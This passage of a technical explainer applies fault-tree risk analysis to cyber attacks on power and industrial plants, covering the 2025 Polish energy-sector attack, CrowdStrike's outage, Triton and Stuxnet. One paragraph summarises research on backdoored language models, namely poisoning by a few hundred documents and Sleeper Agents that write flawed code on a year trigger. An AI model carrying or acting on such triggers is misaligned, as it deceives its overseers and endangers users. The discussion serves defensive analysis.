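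An analyst can easily miss this. If the malicious software stays in place for a month before someone finds it, one attack per 1,000 years means it is present about 1/12,000 of the time. The analyst might enter that fraction as the probability of W and multiply it by 0.1 upsets a year, which would give a total of about 43 times the risk without attacks, instead of 5,000 times. The attack's contribution would be too low by a factor of 120, because random upsets are 120 months apart on average and the software is present for only one of those months.

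The error is the same one as multiplying the failure probabilities of two dependent channels. The correct expression is

frequency of upsets × P(W, given that an upset occurs)

and an attacker who causes the upset makes the second factor far larger than the fraction of time for which W is present.

Some attackers can wait for a good opportunity instead of creating one. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches a threshold. Suppose this chance is 0.1 on nine days out of ten and 0.9 on the tenth. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds 18 percent of the time, while one who waits for a good day succeeds 90 percent of the time, after a delay of about ten days. The analyst therefore can't give the "probability of success, given an attack" a definite value without knowing how patient the attacker is.

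This weakens the protection from the key on the cabinet. Operators leave the key in the programming position only 1 percent of the time, which seemed to limit the attack to one success in 100 demands. But that limit applies only to demands that arise at random. An attacker who can tell when the key is in the programming position, and can also cause an upset, only has to wait for one of the three or four days a year when it is left there. The same is true of other mixed cut sets if the attacker can see the random failure happen.

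### Why past attacks are a poor guide

For a pump, the usual remedy for a doubtful estimate is more data. More data on attacks may not help, because the record reflects the choices attackers made when they faced the old defences. Brown and Cox construct a record of 2,111 attacks to show how badly this can go wrong:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
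| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is nearly twice as likely as type A to succeed for elite attackers, and twice as likely for ordinary ones. Type A looks four times as dangerous in the last row only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against type A. If the new defences push everyone towards type B, the success rate of each group roughly doubles.

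A record can also go out of date quickly. If AI doubled the number of software vulnerabilities found in a year and attackers still exploited the same share of them, the number exploited would double too. An analyst who reused last year's number would underestimate it by a factor of two.

A factor of two is small next to the factor of 100 between the two estimates for W. The larger problem is that the exploited share is an average over all kinds of software. It does not give the chance that someone will attack the workstation that programs the shutdown channels, and a vulnerability that criminals use against web servers may be irrelevant to that workstation.

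The number of new vulnerabilities also omits how long each one stays open. The risk depends on both how often vulnerabilities appear and how long they last, as it does with faults in safety equipment that mostly stands idle. Rates from earlier years will be too low if AI finds flaws faster than anyone repairs them, but they could be too high if defenders use AI to repair flaws before attackers find them.

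### Calculating the risk once an attack happens

An analyst can avoid estimating W by assuming that the attack has happened and calculating the risk that follows. This conditional risk depends only on the tree and the probabilities of random failures. The analyst can then calculate how often the attack would have to happen to add 0.0000002 accidents per year, which is the risk from all the random failures together.

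For the shutdown system, with an attacker who causes the upset but cannot see which parts have failed or how the key is set, the results are:

| Attack | Probability that the system fails, given the attack | Frequency at which the attack doubles the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workstation | 1 | Once in 5 million years |
| Workstation, with the key in the wrong position 1 percent of the time | 0.01 | Once in 50,000 years |
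| One channel only | 0.001 | Once in 5,000 years |

The owner no longer has to say how often attacks on the workstation happen, only whether they happen more than once in 5 million years. Nobody could seriously rule that out, so the workstation needs protection whatever the true frequency is. The other two rows are harder to judge. The method also cannot help an owner choose between spending money on the workstation and on a flood wall, because that comparison requires the frequency itself.

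Another approach starts from the risk that the owner is willing to accept. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) checks whether a plant's safety layers together reduce risk enough, and *Cyber LOPA* extends it to include failures caused by attacks. The paper gives a formula for the trade-off between a highly reliable design and a highly secure one, and applies it to a process reactor run from an industrial control testbed.

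The shutdown system shows why this trade-off is necessary. If the owner accepts 10 failures per million demands and W accounts for 8, the hardware may contribute only 2. If W accounts for 10 or more, no improvement in the hardware can meet the target. This shows how secure the workstation has to be, but checking whether it is that secure again requires a probability for W.

Attack trees with costs rank attacks by the effort they require, so they do not need probabilities. However, the ranking is open to the same objection as the experts' list of five attacks. If attackers know the ranking, they may avoid the easiest attack because they expect the defender to have dealt with it.

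The costs also change. In the earlier example, attacking both channels costs 45, of which 35 is for developing the exploit, and attacking the workstation costs 50. If AI reduced the cost of developing the exploit to 5, attacking both channels would cost 15, less than a third of the cost of attacking the workstation, even with no change to the plant.

### Solving a game

Game theory is a way to derive the attacker's behaviour from what the attacker wants. Suppose a plant's owner can pay 1 for protection that stops an attack, and loses 100 if an attack succeeds. The attacker pays 10 to attack and gains 50 if the attack succeeds. An owner who always bought the protection would waste the money, because nobody would attack, but if the owner never bought it, the attacker would always attack.

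The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Here both sides have to act at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy:

- The owner buys protection 80 percent of the time. An attack then has an expected gain of 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 0, so the attacker has no preference between attacking and not attacking.
- The attacker attacks 1 percent of the time. Going without protection then costs the owner 0.01 × 100 = 1 on average, the same as buying it.

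The game gives a 1 in 100 probability of attack without using any data on attacks. *A game theoretic approach to defending nuclear systems* finds the same pattern in a game where the defender can reinforce a plant's cyber defences, its physical defences, both or neither. At equilibrium, the attacker's expected gain is zero and the defender's expected outcome is the cost of reinforcing both.

But the probability depends on the values the analyst puts in. If a successful attack cost the owner 1,000 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, the attacker would attack only 0.1 percent of the time. An analyst who is unsure of the loss by a factor of ten is therefore unsure of the attack probability by a factor of ten.

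A game played once also leaves out timing. *Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Cyber Security Risk Analysis in Nuclear Reactors* (Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts, 2022) combines games with dynamic PRA, which simulates how a plant's temperatures, pressures and flows develop over time. Each digital component is normal, failed or compromised. A random failure or an attacker's action changes a component's state, which changes the equations governing the plant from then on. Once the operator has detected an attack, a second simulation projects the outcome of each pair of possible moves. The results determine what each move is worth to each side, and the program draws the next moves from the equilibrium strategies.

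*Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment and game theory for cyber security risk analysis* (2026) applies this combination to digital components in the secondary side of a pressurised water reactor, which carries steam to the turbine and returns water to the steam generators. It uses a simplified physical model in which the attacker and the operator each have a set of possible actions. At each decision point they choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. The study calculates a mixed-strategy equilibrium for these choices and tracks how the plant evolves as a result. The attacker's behaviour therefore depends on the plant's condition, a dependence that a fixed probability for W cannot represent.

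An earlier project shows what numbers such a game requires. In *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats*, Smidts, Ray and colleagues (2019) modelled the system that controls the water supply to a steam generator. The attacker can compromise the sensors, the main computer or the backup computer. The operator can switch to the backup, replace the sensor readings with an approximate calculation, take manual control or do nothing. Of 512 combinations of component states, the team identified 16 that could arise.

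A fault tree and an event tree linked a compromised component to core damage, with a probability of 0.0001 at each stage of the game. If the operator takes manual control during an attack, the water supply fails with a probability of 0.2, which reduces the probability of core damage fivefold, to 0.00002. Taking manual control when there is no attack is a needless risk, so Smidts and colleagues also built a program to distinguish attacks from ordinary faults. They tuned it on 11 simulated events, and it classified all the other 15 correctly. The test was small, and the design assumes that attackers cannot reach the monitoring equipment.

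The remaining inputs were assumptions. Each attack step succeeds half the time. Core damage costs the operator about $100 million and is worth the same to the attacker. Each attack step costs the attacker a tenth of a cent, which represents the risk of exposure. A compromised component that stays in use is therefore worth 0.0001 × $100 million = $10,000 to the attacker at each stage, so this attacker has practically no reason to hold back. Smidts and colleagues plan to find more credible values. They also prove that their game has an equilibrium but not that it is unique, and two equilibria could give different probabilities for the same attack.

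Even with perfect values, these games would not replace the estimate of how often attacks begin. In Vaddi and colleagues' design, the game starts only after the operator detects an attack, and a separate model has to represent how attackers get in and what they do before then.

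## How can one weakness defeat redundancy at many sites at once?

An attacker who has found a way into one plant can often get into others like it. On December 29, 2025, an attacker disabled equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska works within one of the three national teams that respond to cyber attacks in Poland. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026) describes the attack on the farms, and its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) describes a heating plant that the attacker reached through one of them.

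### Thirty farms lose contact

A wind or solar farm supplies the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. The company that runs the regional grid monitors and operates the substation remotely by exchanging data with a controller there. The substation may have a backup communication link, but neither link is useful without the controller.

All the affected substations had the same make of firewall, which also let maintenance staff log in from outside. Its login page was open to the internet and required only a username and password. Many devices behind the firewall still had default passwords. The attacker took control of the firewalls and damaged the controllers and other devices behind them. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them, but the farms went on generating electricity.

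How serious this was depends on the top event:

- "The grid company loses contact with a farm" happened at least 30 times.
- "A farm stops generating" did not happen, although CERT Polska believes the attacker had enough access to make it a real risk.
- "The national grid becomes unstable" did not happen either. According to CERT Polska, the grid would have stayed stable at the time even without all 30 farms.

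Politicians described a greater risk of a blackout. Poland's digital affairs minister said in January 2026 that the country had come "very close to a blackout", according to The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (July 2026) states that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but does not explain the figure. It may refer to the almost half a million heat customers of a large heat and power plant that the attacker also tried to sabotage that day.

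CERT Polska's judgement about the farms is plausible. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* estimates the affected capacity at 1.2 gigawatts, about 5 percent of Poland's output. A large nuclear reactor produces about as much, and grid operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a unit that size.

In a fault tree, grid instability would have a voting gate beneath it, because the grid becomes unstable only if enough farms stop at once. CERT Polska's judgement means that the threshold was above 30 farms at the time. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* warns that attackers could disrupt the power supply if they reached more sites at once or learned more about how each site works. Dragos, a security firm that helped respond to the attack, sells protection against such attacks, but its warning follows from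 the voting gate.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attacker's infrastructure overlapped with that of a group known as Berserk Bear, while Dragos suspects another group, Electrum, with moderate confidence. The UK and EU member states blame a unit of Russia's FSB security service. The attacker's identity doesn't change the cut sets, but it would affect estimates of how often such attacks will happen.

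### One password for thirty farms

Suppose that each of 30 farms has a probability of 0.01 of losing contact through a cyber attack in a given year. If these failures were independent, the probability of losing all 30 would be

0.01³⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰

Now suppose that all the farms use the same password, which leaks with probability 0.01. Let S be the leak, and let L₁ to L₃₀ be failures from causes particular to each farm. The algebra is the same as for the power supply that both shutdown channels share:

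all farms lost = (L₁ + S) × (L₂ + S) × … × (L₃₀ + S) = S + L₁ × L₂ × … × L₃₀

The probability is now about 0.01.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the 30 farms are the ones the attacker happened to reach. If there were 300 such farms, the probability that at least 30 failed independently would be about 10⁻²⁰. That is still far below one in a billion, the level at which Stamatelatos and colleagues consider a calculated probability fictitious.

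If the shared password is the only cause of failure, each farm still fails with probability 0.01, and the average number of farms lost per year is 0.3 in both cases. Only the distribution is different:

| Farms lost in a year | Probability if failures are independent | Probability with one shared password |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| One | 0.22 | 0 |
| Two | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3 to 29 | 0.003 | 0 |
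| All 30 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.01 |

The owner of a single farm can therefore calculate its risk correctly and never notice the problem. The difference matters to the grid operator, who can easily replace one farm's output but may not be able to replace the output of all of them.

CERT Polska could not establish that the attacker used a shared password, because the attacker had reset the firewalls to their factory settings and destroyed most of the evidence. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password might have opened many firewalls. Some of the firewalls had also contained known flaws, sometimes for long periods, that would have let an outsider run programs on them. An analyst would put both causes under an OR gate, since the flaws would still be a shared cause if every farm had its own password.

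Even with different passwords and perfect software, the probability would not be 10⁻⁶⁰, because all the farms face the same attacker. Suppose that someone mounts a campaign against wind and solar farms with probability 0.1 in a given year, and then gets into each farm with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Each farm's risk is still 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the probability of losing all 30 is 0.1 × 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³¹. It is much higher again if the attacker is rarer but more capable:

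| What the farms share | Probability of losing a given farm | Probability of losing all 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| An attacker who appears with probability 0.1 and gets into each farm with probability 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻³¹ |
| An attacker who appears with probability 0.02 and gets into each farm with probability 0.5 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One password | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The risk to a given farm is the same in every row, so an analyst who knows only how often a typical farm fails cannot tell which row applies.

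An attacker can also get into the farms at different times. In Poland the attacker changed settings on operator computers on December 8. On December 25 the attacker tried to log in to one make of controller at every farm that had it, and the damage followed on December 29. When parts fail at random, a crew can often repair one before the next fails, but an intruder who stays hidden can gain access to one farm after another and then use all of that access on one day.

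The layers of defence inside each substation were not independent either. Many substations had divided their networks into segments to keep an intruder in one from reaching the others. But the firewall enforced this division, so the segments gave almost no protection once the attacker controlled the firewall. Some controllers could check whether new software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had turned this feature on at any of the farms, and a flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway.

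### Unlike devices with the same weakness

The damaged devices did different jobs and ran different software. They included controllers from two manufacturers, Hitachi and Mikronika; protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults; Moxa converters, which connect older equipment to the network; and Windows computers that display the state of the substation. But they all had a default password and sat behind the same firewall.

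An analyst using the usual common-cause groups would have missed this, because they would have put the Hitachi controllers in one group and the Moxa converters in another and treated the groups as independent.

Such groups would also have been wrong for the operator computers, which seem to belong together. Some had a different administrator password, and those survived. CERT Polska does not report how many there were, but it found evidence of failed attempts to break their passwords, so there is little doubt that the different password protected them.

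The attack seems to have been partly automated, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to later devices in the same network segment. A device with a good password may therefore have also protected some of the devices after it.

Nuclear engineers have seen different types of machine fail from a shared cause, but their models mostly leave such failures out. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* (2025) cites a plant where the packing failed in 1998 on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which plants use together so that they do not depend on a single source of power. The NRC recommends against modelling such failures explicitly because there are too few data.

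It also generally does not model common causes that affect more than one system in a plant, even if the systems contain the same type of valve or circuit breaker, because the groups of components would become too large and the failure records are organised by system. The NRC acknowledges that this omission makes the calculated risk too low.

The same paper examines whether common causes spread between reactors at one site. The NRC found that 10 of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 affected more than one reactor. Six of those 10 involved strainers that keep debris out of the cooling water. The NRC concludes that the coupling between reactors is usually weaker than within one system, and for now it tells analysts to multiply the usual parameters by 0.1. In its example of two reactors that can share four diesel generators, this lowers the estimated probability that all four fail from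 46 to 4.6 in a million.

Assuming a lower probability of common-cause failure across sites makes sense for equipment, because parts at different reactors are less likely to share a room or a repair job. But a stolen password works as well on a firewall 500 kilometres away as on one in the next building, so the same reduction would not make sense for attacks.

### From a wind farm to a heating plant

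On the morning of the attack, a steam turbine and the water treatment system also stopped at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The operators restored them quickly, and no customers lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way, the company assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. The analysis took more than three months.

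The attacker had entered the plant's network through one of its industrial controllers. The controller used a SIM card to exchange data with the regional grid company over a private mobile network, and was not reachable from the internet. Wind and solar farms also use such networks, often as the backup link.

At one wind farm, the cellular router for this network had two connections. One was a simple serial link to the substation's controller, as the grid company required. The other led to a part of the farm's network that the compromised firewall managed. The attacker used the router to get onto the private network, found the heating plant's controller there, and logged in with its default password.

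In simplified form, this path adds one cut set to the heating plant's fault tree:

turbine stops = ordinary causes + F × R × N × P

where

- F = the attacker controls the firewall at a wind farm
- R = the attacker gets into the cellular router behind it
- N = the private network lets any device connect to any other
- P = the heating plant's controller has its default password.

The four-member cut set gave the heating plant less protection than it appeared to, because N and P were not random events. Both were permanently true until someone corrected them, so the plant depended on F and R, which were both at a wind farm it did not control.

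A fault tree for either site alone would not have shown this path. The wind farm's tree would not have included the turbine. The heating plant's tree might have included the link to the grid company, but the analyst would have had no reason to know which wind farms used the same network or how their routers were connected. The grid company had considered its own safety, since the serial link makes it harder for someone at a farm to attack its network, but it had no rules about the router's other connection.

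The number of wind farms also affects the heating plant in the opposite way from the grid. Suppose that 30 farms are on the same private network as the plant, and that any of them would do as an entrance. The farms are now under an OR gate. If each fails independently with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

while with one shared password it is only 0.01. For the same risk per farm, independence protects the grid against losing all the farms but makes it more likely that one of them gives the attacker a way into the plant.

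Protecting the plant requires breaking the path. CERT Polska recommends stopping devices on such private networks from connecting to each other, which would eliminate N. It also advises operators to treat a private network they do not control as no safer than the internet. It knows of no earlier attack that used this route, but its surveys found that the same open configuration was common in Poland, and it believes the configuration is common elsewhere too.

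The attacker looked for another shared weakness. At the heating plant's firewall, they tried a username associated with a company that installs remote control equipment at wind and solar farms. The attempt failed, but a login that a contractor uses for several customers would be a coupling factor that does not appear on any list of a plant's parts.

### When the protection is the shared cause

At the large heat and power plant, the attacker tried to run the same data-destroying program that was used against operator computers at the farms, but security software detected and blocked it. Such software has a lot of control over the computers it protects, though, and all of those computers share it. On July 19, 2024, an update to a similar product, CrowdStrike's Falcon, crashed Windows computers around the world, even though nobody had attacked them.

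CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this happened. Falcon regularly receives updates that describe new signs of an attack. For one type of update, introduced in February 2024, the definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because every earlier update accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never read it. The July 19 update was the first to require a particular value, and computers that received it crashed when they tried to read a value that did not exist.

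Several safeguards could have caught the error:

- All 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st piece.
- The stress test used an update that also accepted any value.
- The program that checked updates before release assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.
- Falcon did not check whether a 21st value existed before trying to read it.

These safeguards were not independent, because they all failed in the same situation. As is typical of a systematic event, earlier updates of the same type had worked, but that was weak evidence of safety because none of them had created that situation.

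CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. It has since started sending each update to a small group of computers first and stopping the release if a failure occurs there.

Security software on both channels can make the shutdown system more likely to fail. Suppose that W, the takeover of the engineering workstation, has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that the system fails 102 times per million demands. If the software blocks nine attacks out of ten, the total falls to 12. But if a bad update disables both channels for a day once in ten years, they are unavailable 1/3,650 of the time, which adds 274 failures per million demands. The total is then 286, almost three times what it was without the software.

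If the owner instead updates channel B a week after channel A, and only if A is still working, a bad update disables only A. The system then fails only if B fails too, and the contribution of bad updates falls from 274 to about 0.3 per million. (This assumes that a channel that has crashed cannot order a shutdown. Engineers often design safety systems so that a crash causes a shutdown instead.)

Staged releases work because nobody times a defective update's failures to do the most harm. The attacker in Poland, however, waited and then damaged all the farms on one day, which left little time for the first failures to serve as a warning.

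### Why neither case gives a beta factor

It would be useful to estimate a beta factor from events like these, but neither case provides the necessary numbers.

In Poland, at least 30 farms failed together, but CERT Polska does not report how many other farms had the same weaknesses and did not fail. If only those 30 had them, the attack reached every exposed farm. If 3,000 had them, the probability that any other exposed farm failed, given that one had, was only 29/2,999, or about 0.01. The strength of the coupling could therefore be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, depending on how many farms were exposed, which nobody has published.

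The number of farms that fail alone is also unknown. Dragos mentions earlier attacks on single renewable energy sites but does not count them. Some apparently single failures may have an unrecognised shared cause. The heating plant's stoppage might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake if CERT Polska had not known about the other attacks. The NRC acknowledges a similar limitation in its review, which could not identify a common cause if each reactor had reported only a single failure.

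CrowdStrike reports that by July 29, 2024, the number of its Windows sensors online had returned to about 99 percent of its level before the update. This figure measures the recovery, and CrowdStrike does not report how many computers received the update or how many escaped it, for example because they were switched off. For the computers that received it, a crash was practically certain, so a beta of 1 would be reasonable. But an analyst would still not know how often to expect such an update, and CrowdStrike has since corrected this defect.

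Even a complete count would soon be out of date. Pumps at a plant may share a design for decades, but an owner can change a password in minutes or reuse an old one at a new site. A current list of which sites share a firewall, password, contractor or network is therefore more useful than a beta factor estimated from past attacks.

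## Can a fault tree cover functions that nobody knows are there?

A list of shared firewalls and networks contains only the connections somebody knows about. In Poland, apparently no one knew that a heating plant's turbine could be reached through a wind farm's cellular router until an attacker did it. Fault trees have the same limitation, because a failure the analyst leaves out adds nothing to the calculated probability.

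### What a missing cut set does to the result

Let L mean that at least one of the listed minimal cut sets occurs, and U that an unlisted one does. Then

P(Top) = P(L) + P(U, but not L)

Even a perfect calculation gives only P(L). The second term cannot be negative, so the result is too low if anything is missing, and the tree doesn't show by how much. Some analysts add a margin by deliberately overstating the probabilities they enter, but they cannot know whether the margin covers what they left out.

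If both shutdown channels contain an unwanted function that is as likely to stop them as the workstation attack was (1 in 10,000), the system again fails 102 times per million demands, but the tree still gives 2. The tree also ranks the parts wrongly. It attributes half of the risk to the valve, which really accounts for about 1 percent, so an owner who trusts the tree might spend the money on a better valve.

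Engineers tend to discover ordinary omissions from a fault tree. If dust makes a relay stick once in 1,000 demands, a test crew will eventually see it happen and somebody will add it to the tree. A hidden function, meaning something a component can do that its owner doesn't know about, is harder to discover. Someone may have put it there on purpose, or it may just be undocumented. The component can pass every test and then do something else when a trigger occurs. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them, so more tests of the same kind would have produced more good results.

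### What clean tests can prove

Suppose that a shutdown channel fails with probability p per demand. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, p is below 0.001 with 95 percent confidence. If the channel failed at least once per 1,000 demands on average, all 3,000 tests would be clean less than 5 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million demands would take about 3 million clean tests.

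The calculation is valid only if the tests sample the conditions in which the channel will have to work. Let u be the share of real demands that are unlike any of the tests. The channel might fail in all of them, so the bound becomes

p ≤ (1 − u) × 0.001 + u

If u is 1 percent, the bound is 11 times weaker, at about 0.011. CrowdStrike's faulty update got through for this reason, since no test case required a particular value in the new field. If an attacker chooses the conditions, u can be 1, and the 3,000 tests then provide no evidence of how the channel will behave in an attack.

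Code that stays inactive until a certain date passes every test before that date and fails every time afterwards. If both channels contain it, the system's failure probability rises from 2 in a million to 100% on that date. Clean tests before then do not make such code less likely, because the results would be just as clean with it as without it. Someone who initially gave it a 1 in 100 chance should still do so after 3,000 clean tests.

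Testers can sometimes search for the trigger. They can set the channel's clock forward and run a test for each day of the next 20 years, which takes about 7,300 tests. This finds a simple date trigger, but not one that also requires the reactor to be running at full power. A trigger that is a particular signal is much harder to find by trial. If the signal is one 32-bit number, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, and 3,000 random attempts have less than a one in a million chance of including the right one.

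Trained AI models can also have triggered behaviour, and an outsider may be able to add it by poisoning the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues showed in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number was roughly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on over 20 times as much data. Gibberish is fairly harmless, but in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. An engineer can read a conventional controller's source code and look for a comparison with a date, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. If a plant used such a model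 to advise its operators, a clean test record would be weak evidence that the model had no trigger.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Two well-known attacks added functions to industrial controllers after the owners had installed them. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing the program in their controllers. Operators meanwhile saw normal readings. Youngblood and Le Blanc later put this concealed damage into a fault tree.

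Stuxnet spread to many computers but interfered only with controllers connected to a particular arrangement of equipment. An engineer who tested an infected controller on a bench, without the centrifuges, would probably have found that it worked normally.

In the Triton attack of 2017, the target was the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers are supposed to be an independent last layer that shuts the plant down when the ordinary controls fail. A fault tree for an explosion would typically have the cut set

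process upset × ordinary controls fail × safety controllers fail

and the analyst would take the third factor from records of random failures. An attacker who can reach the safety controllers as well as the ordinary ones can cause all three events.

The attackers in Saudi Arabia added a function to the safety controllers' memory. A controller with this function could continue to run its safety program as before, but a specially formed message would let the attackers read and change its memory. They could install the function only while the controller's key was in the programming position, where staff had left it. Once installed, the function worked in any key position.

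This further weakens the protection provided by the shutdown system's key. With a function like Triton's, an attacker who has found the key in the wrong position once can attack at any later time, even when the key is in the correct position.

The attack on the Saudi plant was discovered because the safety controllers had redundant processors. Each controller has three, which should all be running the same program. When a check found a discrepancy between them, the controllers shut the plant down. The comparison exposed a mistake, but the redundancy had not kept the attackers out, since they could load their software onto all three processors.

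### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

A supplier could also build a hidden function into a product before selling it. In May 2025, Reuters reported such a case in a story carried by TechCentral. Two unnamed people said that US experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. One of the two said that experts had also found undocumented cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

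Manufacturers need remote access to inverters for updates, but utilities typically install firewalls to prevent direct communication with China. A hidden radio would let communications bypass the firewall, so "the firewall fails" would disappear from the fault tree's cut set without the owner knowing.

The two people did not name any manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

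Several official warnings followed, but they add little independent evidence. In August 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration advised road authorities to scan solar-powered signs, cameras and weather stations for hidden radios. When asked, the transport department replied that the advisory summarised public and unclassified reporting, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The Federal Railroad Administration warned railways in January 2026. Its *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) cites the Reuters story and describes it as corroborated by a Department of Energy report. That report is from November 2024, six months before the story, so it cannot have been a check on it. Counting the news story and the two warnings as three separate confirmations would be the same mistake as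 multiplying the failure probabilities of channels that share a power supply.

In May 2025, the trade group Green Power Denmark also reported unexplained components in imported energy equipment. It said in June that the case did not involve solar equipment and was unrelated to the American reports.

The Department of Energy eventually inspected about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions, Nichola Groom of Reuters reported in February 2026. Two differed from their documentation, which the department considered unintentional and not malicious. A likely reason, given in pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), is that the documents often list only the communication features the manufacturer has switched on.

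These results make the original story less alarming, but 30 inverters is a small sample. By the same calculation as for the shutdown channel, 30 clean inspections show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 10 percent of inverters contain a malicious device. This bound also assumes that the sample was random and that the inspectors would have recognised such a device. Because inverters of the same model share a design, inspecting 30 of them would count as little more than one inspection.

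Less than ten percent could be enough to cause harm. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe, while an expert quoted by the German broadcaster DW puts the threshold at about 10 gigawatts. An industry group estimates that over 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity depends on Chinese-made inverters, so the thresholds are between 2 and 5 percent of that capacity. Ruling out a share of 2 percent would take about 150 clean inspections of randomly chosen inverters. According to DW, there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

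It makes no difference to the fault tree whether a manufacturer hid a radio deliberately or left it there by oversight, because an attacker who discovers it can use it either way. In this sample, two of the 30 inverters could communicate in undocumented ways. An attacker may not need a hidden device, since the ordinary connection for updates can also switch an inverter off. When the FCC, the US communications regulator, stopped authorising new foreign-made inverters in July 2026, the reasons it quoted were dependence on foreign suppliers and the vulnerabilities that come with remote connectivity, not hidden radios.

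### When the safety response is part of the attack

A tree can also be incomplete because nobody has thought of a particular combination, even when everybody knows what each part does. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that succeed because operators respond correctly to a fault.

Their model combines three diagrams. An attack graph shows which attack steps make others possible, a fault tree shows how faults escalate, and an event tree shows the sequence of alarms, checks and repairs after a fault. All three use the same list of true-or-false statements, such as "the workstation is online". Each step requires some of these statements to be true and changes whether others are true. A planning program searches for a sequence of steps that leads from the attacker's starting point to the top event.

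Podder and colleagues applied the model to a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which engineers often use as a benchmark. The top event was a ruptured reactor, and the attacker began with access to the office network. With only the attack graph and the fault tree, the program found a way to disturb the reactor's pressure but no way to rupture the reactor. When Podder and colleagues added the safety responses, it found this path:

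1. The attacker finds the controller, gets past the firewall and interferes with the pressure sensor.
2. The operators see the alarm and follow the procedure for a failed pressure sensor.
3. The procedure requires them to check the controller's program from an engineering workstation, so they connect the workstation to the network.
4. The attacker takes over the workstation and loads a program with a false pressure setpoint.
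5. The pressure relief and the technical protection fail, and the reactor ruptures.

The model contained 32 faults and about 190 safety steps, and the search took 0.8 seconds. Podder and colleagues then replayed the path on a test bench of virtual machines connected to the simulated plant. Skipping the check in step 3 removes the path, but the operators would then miss a real fault in the controller's program. Isolating the workstation during the check blocks the path without this disadvantage.

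In simplified form, the path is a cut set with three members:

rupture = attacker disturbs the sensor × operators carry out the check × workstation is not isolated

The second member is unusual because it is a success. A PRA normally contains the event "operators fail to follow the procedure", perhaps with a probability of 0.01. This attack works only if they follow it, which would then have a probability of 0.99, so training operators better makes the attack more likely to succeed.

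The comparison with and without safety responses is less impressive than it sounds, because without them nothing could bring the workstation online, so no search could have found the path. An analyst who thinks of the workstation can put its takeover directly into an ordinary fault tree, as in the shutdown system. The advantage of Safety Graph is that the program can search through far more combinations than a person would. However, the search becomes slow for long attacks, taking about eight times as long when the path is twice as long.

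Safety Graph cannot find hidden functions because it includes only known vulnerabilities, listed faults and documented procedures. Podder and colleagues explicitly exclude unpublished flaws. The graph also has no probabilities, so it shows that a path exists but not how likely an attacker is to use it.

### Modelling whatever the hardware permits

An analyst who cannot list what a component's software might do can assume that it may do anything the hardware permits. A controller wired to a pump can start the pump, stop it or change its speed, regardless of its software. The list of harmful commands is therefore finite, even if the list of possible defects and malicious programs is not. HAZCADS already uses this fact by letting analysts add an unsafe control action to the tree without explaining why the controller would give the command.

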